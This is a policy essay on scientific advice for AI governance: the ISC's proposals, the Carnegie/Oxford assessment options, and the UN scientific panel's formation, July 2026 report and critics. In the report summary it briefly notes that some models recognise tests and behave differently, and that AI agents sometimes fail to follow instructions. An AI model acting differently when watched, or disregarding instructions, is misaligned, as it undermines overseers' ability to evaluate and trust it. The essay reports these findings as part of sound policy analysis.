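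Better evidence of the ISC's influence would be a phrase that entered the text soon after the ISC proposed it, or a negotiator's account of where the phrase came from. Without either, the best clue is which requests failed. States accepted the requests that many groups shared but turned down the ISC's most distinctive proposal, the standing role in the General Assembly. This suggests that the ISC had little influence on the final text, although it may have helped to stop negotiators from cutting the existing language on science.

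## Does AI policy need independent scientists, and who can provide them?

States turned down the ISC's plan for scientists in the General Assembly, but they did create a scientific panel on AI, and its first months are a good test of the ISC's case for independent advice. The ISC never set out that case as a formal argument. Pieced together from its papers and Gluckman's speeches, it goes roughly like this:

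1. Governments need a shared view of the evidence before they can make sensible policy on AI.
2. Most of the voices they hear come from industry and the major technological powers, which have interests at stake.
3. A worldwide body of natural and social scientists is less bound by those interests.
4. Governments should therefore take advice from such a body.

The International Science Council (ISC) saw its varied membership as an advantage here. In his launch speech, Gluckman said the ISC's role was to be the "primary interface" between active scientists and the multilateral system (the UN and similar organisations). But even if every step of the argument holds, it supports independent scientists in general, not the ISC in particular.

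### Do governments need to agree on the evidence?

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) describes shared scientific understanding as a precondition for progress on other global problems, including climate change, biodiversity and radiation, but not a guarantee of it. The paper grew out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative held in July 2024.

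AI is a harder case because the evidence changes so quickly. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late. For example, a government that waits for proof that AI can help an amateur build a biological weapon may not get that proof until after an attack.

Scientists can also describe what nobody knows yet. A minister who hears that experts disagree about a risk, and that the worst outcome would be terrible, can decide to be careful before the experts agree. Governments need a shared view of the evidence and its gaps, but they shouldn't wait for consensus before acting.

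### Companies have a stake, but they also have the data

Few would dispute that governments listen to AI companies. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future*, recalled a G7 table where heads of state sat with technology chief executives while the rest of the world looked on. Gluckman (2025), in *Science Diplomacy and the Global State of Affairs*, argued that some non-state actors now have at least as much influence as many countries, and that governments can't regulate them fast enough.

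The companies that build the strongest AI models also hold much of the evidence about them. According to the panel, developers largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. One promising way to check whether a model is being honest is to train a second program to predict this from the model's internal activity. Outsiders can do this with a closed model only if the developer gives them access to its internals. Without such access, a panel of independent scientists has to work largely from what companies publish.

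This is a serious objection, but it is a better argument for giving scientists access than for doing without them. Governments can require companies to report test results, as they do in aviation and medicine. Pouget and colleagues suggested that trusted intermediaries collect confidential data from companies and anonymise it before passing it on. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues similarly argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) that policy should help to generate evidence as well as draw on it. All of these measures depend on governments, because the ISC can't compel companies to act.

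### How independent are scientists?

Scientists also depend on funders. Many academies rely on their governments, and most of the ISC's own large funders are public bodies. Gluckman acknowledged in his July 2026 essay *Modern science* that political, philanthropic or corporate patronage has always shaped science. Universities aren't free of AI companies' influence either. Oweke pointed out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that industry heavily funds AI research, and that this funding favours commercial uses over the study of AI's effects on society.

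The best reply is that a worldwide body depends on many backers who want different things. A Chinese academy and an American one would each notice if the other tried to insert its government's position into a joint report. This protects reasonably well against national bias, although the two academies might also avoid conflict by leaving out whatever they disagree about.

It does nothing about the interests that scientists share. Nearly all of them would like more research funding and more influence over policy, and the ISC was asking the UN for that influence. That doesn't make its argument wrong, but the ISC is also an interested party on how much governments should listen to scientists.

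### Would governments listen?

Pouget and colleagues argued that scientific rigour alone doesn't win political support, and that governments are more likely to accept findings they helped to produce. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), representatives of 195 governments approve the summary for policy-makers line by line. This gives the findings political weight, but the whole process takes five to seven years, and critics have accused the IPCC of softening its predictions to get agreement.

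The ISC's Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research produces solid work on climate change in Antarctica and advises the countries in the Antarctic Treaty System. But those countries have been negotiating over protected areas in the Southern Ocean since 2002.

An outside report can still succeed if it is good enough. Pouget and colleagues cited the 2006 Stern Review on the economics of climate change, which the UN drew on without any formal arrangement. But the UK government had commissioned that review, so it is a poor precedent for a report with no government behind it.

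Gluckman wrote in 2025 that governments "are not that altruistic" and act in their own interest, so scientists have to persuade them that cooperation serves that interest. He also described the place of science in the multilateral system as "in some cases, tokenistic".

### What has Gluckman said about trust in science?

Governments may also ignore scientists because voters distrust them. Gluckman's 2025 paper attributes this distrust more to science's position as an elite institution than to the knowledge scientists produce. People who feel that elites have failed them count scientists among those elites.

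He thought the Covid pandemic made this worse, even though the vaccines were a huge success. Politicians said they were "just following the science" while pursuing other aims, political and scientific leaders too often failed to admit uncertainty, and some public scientists were dogmatic or paternalistic. People confused the debate over vaccine mandates, which was partly about freedom, with the debate over whether vaccines work.

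In his 2026 essay, Gluckman wrote that most people still have fairly high trust in science, but that science has become more partisan as it touches on people's values. He also blamed scientists for exaggerating the likely impact of their work. He thought AI might strain the relationship between science and society even more than genetic modification did, because companies are developing it in a "rather unconstrained manner".

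Gluckman wanted "a more unified voice from science", but he also criticised leaders who hid uncertainty during the pandemic. Experts disagree about which AI risks are most important, and scientists may have to hide that disagreement to speak with one voice.

### How did the Carnegie and Oxford paper rate the ISC?

In their workshop paper, Pouget and colleagues rated three candidates to host a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI: the ISC, the OECD, and the network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that study and test advanced AI. The host would organise and support a group of independent academics, who would write the report.

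| Criterion | ISC | OECD | AI safety institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence: resources, expertise, connections | Uncertain | Strong | Uncertain |
| Independence from any one government, company or viewpoint | Strong | Mixed | Mixed |
| Robustness to disputes among members or funders | Mixed | Mixed | Strong |
| Global inclusiveness | Strong | Mixed | Weak |

The OECD did well on competence because it already publishes yearly expert reports, such as its *Economic Outlook*. The safety institutes had technical staff and contacts in the companies, but they were new and belonged to a small group of mostly rich countries. China was not a member of either, but the ISC had Chinese members. This was probably its biggest advantage, since a report on advanced AI needs support from the countries that build the technology.

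Pouget and colleagues thought the ISC would need outside funding for such a large project, and that its funders could threaten its independence and robustness. They also doubted that it would have as much leverage with companies as governments do.

The ratings are best treated as informed opinion, because Pouget and colleagues used no formal scoring method and called them "initial indications". Gluckman had also announced four months earlier that the ISC had decided against assessing AI. Hosting a report written by others would have been less work than assessing AI itself, but the ISC doesn't appear to have pursued it.

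### Why did they want two reports?

Pouget and colleagues didn't think one report could do everything. Including more countries and topics wins support but takes time, while a small group of scientists can work quickly but may be ignored. They therefore proposed two:

- The UN would publish a broad report on AI's risks and benefits every few years, and governments would help to produce it, much as they do in the IPCC.
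- Another organisation would host a yearly report on advanced AI alone, with independent academics in control of the text.

The yearly report would continue one that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was already leading for the UK government. The two organisations could share experts and hold joint events, but each could publish without waiting for the other.

Robert Trager, a core contributor to the workshop paper, later helped propose a way to combine scientific rigour and political legitimacy inside the UN. In *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), Morse, Trager and Lall recommended a council of 40 member states alongside a committee of 15–20 technical experts. States didn't adopt this proposal either.

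### How did the UN form its panel?

The panel that states created in August 2025 combines the first report's broad scope with the second's yearly schedule and independent authors. Pouget and colleagues had warned against something similar a year earlier because they thought a purely scientist-led UN process might dilute the material on AI risks and still fail to win governments' support.

Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explained why negotiators left the panel to write its own rules of procedure. The developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the panel, and richer countries strongly opposed this. Both sides wanted to protect the panel from big technology companies, but they couldn't agree on detailed principles.

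The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set rules for membership of its scientific panel on AI. The Secretary-General had to hold an open call and recommend 40 experts, with no more than two from any one country or employer and no UN staff. Candidates had to disclose all conflicts of interest. States also excluded military AI from the panel's work.

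There were more than 2,600 candidates for the panel, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. UNESCO, the UN's digital office and the UN's agency for communications technology, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), reviewed them. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United States called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine objected to the Russian member, who it said helped to manage a state-owned bank.

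The American vote supports the objection that governments may ignore the panel, since companies in the United States build many of the strongest models. But the panel's independence also helped here, because if governments had to approve its findings line by line, the United States could have delayed or weakened the report.

The members elected two co-chairs. Bengio, a Canadian, won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, and still works on AI safety. Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-founded the news site Rappler and received the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

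### What did the panel report in July 2026?

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after about three months of work and more than 60 online meetings. Its members concluded that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Some models can also recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is less reassuring.

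The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes don't. It also found that a few firms and countries dominate the technology. In 2025, private companies produced 91% of notable models, and the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. The benefits depend heavily on local conditions. For example, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening worked because clinics could treat the patients afterwards.

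The panel's members acknowledged that they couldn't reach conclusions on several questions. Young American workers in jobs exposed to AI had seen a relative fall in employment of about 15%, but Danish data showed almost no effect. The panel also found little evidence on whether existing AI rules work, which makes it harder for governments to decide which ones to copy.

### Did governments use the report in Geneva?

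The report reached every government on 1 July, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). Officials had little time to study it before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva five days later. The panel was due to present its findings there, with more than 30 members attending, according to a United Nations press release (2026).

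The Geneva meeting was unlikely to show whether the findings would change policy, because the UN General Assembly resolution required its co-chairs only to write a summary. The 2027 meeting in New York will be a better test, because its co-chairs must hold talks among governments on common priorities for governing AI. The panel plans to publish its first full report that year.

### What have critics said about the panel?

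The most damaging criticism is that the panel disclosed too little about its funding and its members' interests. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, noted that the panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions. It also published no declarations of its members' interests. The General Assembly had required members to disclose their interests, but not to publish them. Tucker and colleagues said these omissions were not evidence that anyone had captured the panel, but they wanted public declarations, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and rules on when members must step aside.

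These are reasonable requests, particularly because four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke. Excluding such members would mean losing knowledge that academics don't have, but readers should be able to see who they are and what they own. Full publication would go further than the IPCC's practice, which is for members to make confidential declarations to a committee, but the European Medicines Agency already publishes its experts' declarations.

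In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties don't prove that a donor influenced the findings, but they are hard to judge while the details are private.

Tucker and colleagues also thought the panel had played down disagreement. The panel's members described the report as a "broad consensus" that none of them had to endorse in full, but didn't show who disagreed about what. The UK had asked the panel in February to publish rules for handling differences of opinion. The criticism is fair, although the report does set out conflicting evidence on jobs from American and Danish studies. Governments can't learn from it whether the panel's own experts disagree about losing control of AI.

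Another complaint was that the panel criticised developers for testing their own systems but relied on evidence from developers and people close to them. This reliance is partly unavoidable while companies hold the data, but the panel could have explained how it allowed for the bias.

The Manushya Foundation, a campaign group, called the panel redundant because UNESCO and the ITU already work on AI. It also accused the panel of hiding behind neutrality and avoiding the question of who owns the technology. The charge of duplication is weak for those two agencies. Both help staff the panel's secretariat, and the panel describes itself as the only standing UN body with a mandate to assess AI regularly. The panel overlaps more with Bengio's yearly report on AI safety, which came out again in 2026 and which the panel cites, though the panel covers many more subjects. Governments now have two reports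 from independent scientists, both of which Bengio helps lead, but they still don't have one that governments helped write.

The panel doesn't appear to have answered Tucker and colleagues publicly, but its report includes some safeguards. Members promise not to take instructions from governments or anyone else, and the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content. Neither safeguard requires members to disclose their shareholdings or the panel to explain how it settles disagreements.

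### The September 2026 remarks on "apocalyptic" rhetoric

At an event in New York on 21 September 2026, three members of the panel criticised extreme claims about AI. AFP's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) reports that a journalist had asked about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had said that the people building AI thought it might wipe out humanity by 2030. Joëlle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful" and that scientists should work out what they know and don't know.

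Barral may well be right, but Google DeepMind would benefit if people worried less about AI, so his remark shows why the panel needs clear rules on conflicts of interest. Ressa and Bengio, neither of whom worked for a large AI company, made similar points. Ressa thought the debate was turning into ideology, with people treating AI risk as either the end of humanity or nothing much. Bengio wanted to separate what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, on which experts still disagree.

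The co-chairs still take the danger seriously. In July, Bengio had said that science cannot guarantee AI won't cause catastrophic harm, and Ressa had called the risks to "our species" too high. Their position is close to Gluckman's in 2023, when he complained about extreme claims on both sides.

### What has the ISC said about the panel?

Neither the ISC nor Gluckman appears to have commented publicly on the panel's report. Gluckman's essay on modern science came out twelve days later and discusses AI at some length, but doesn't mention the panel. The ISC's apparent silence is surprising because it wants to be the main link between scientists and the UN.

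The ISC could still help the panel without doing its own assessment of AI. The panel wrote its preliminary report quickly and plans to consult more outside experts for the next one. The ISC could find reviewers in countries and disciplines that the panel's 40 members don't cover, and it could ask its academies to publish their disagreements with the draft. That would cost far less than a yearly assessment, and it would use the ISC's greatest strength, its wide membership, to help the panel handle disagreement.
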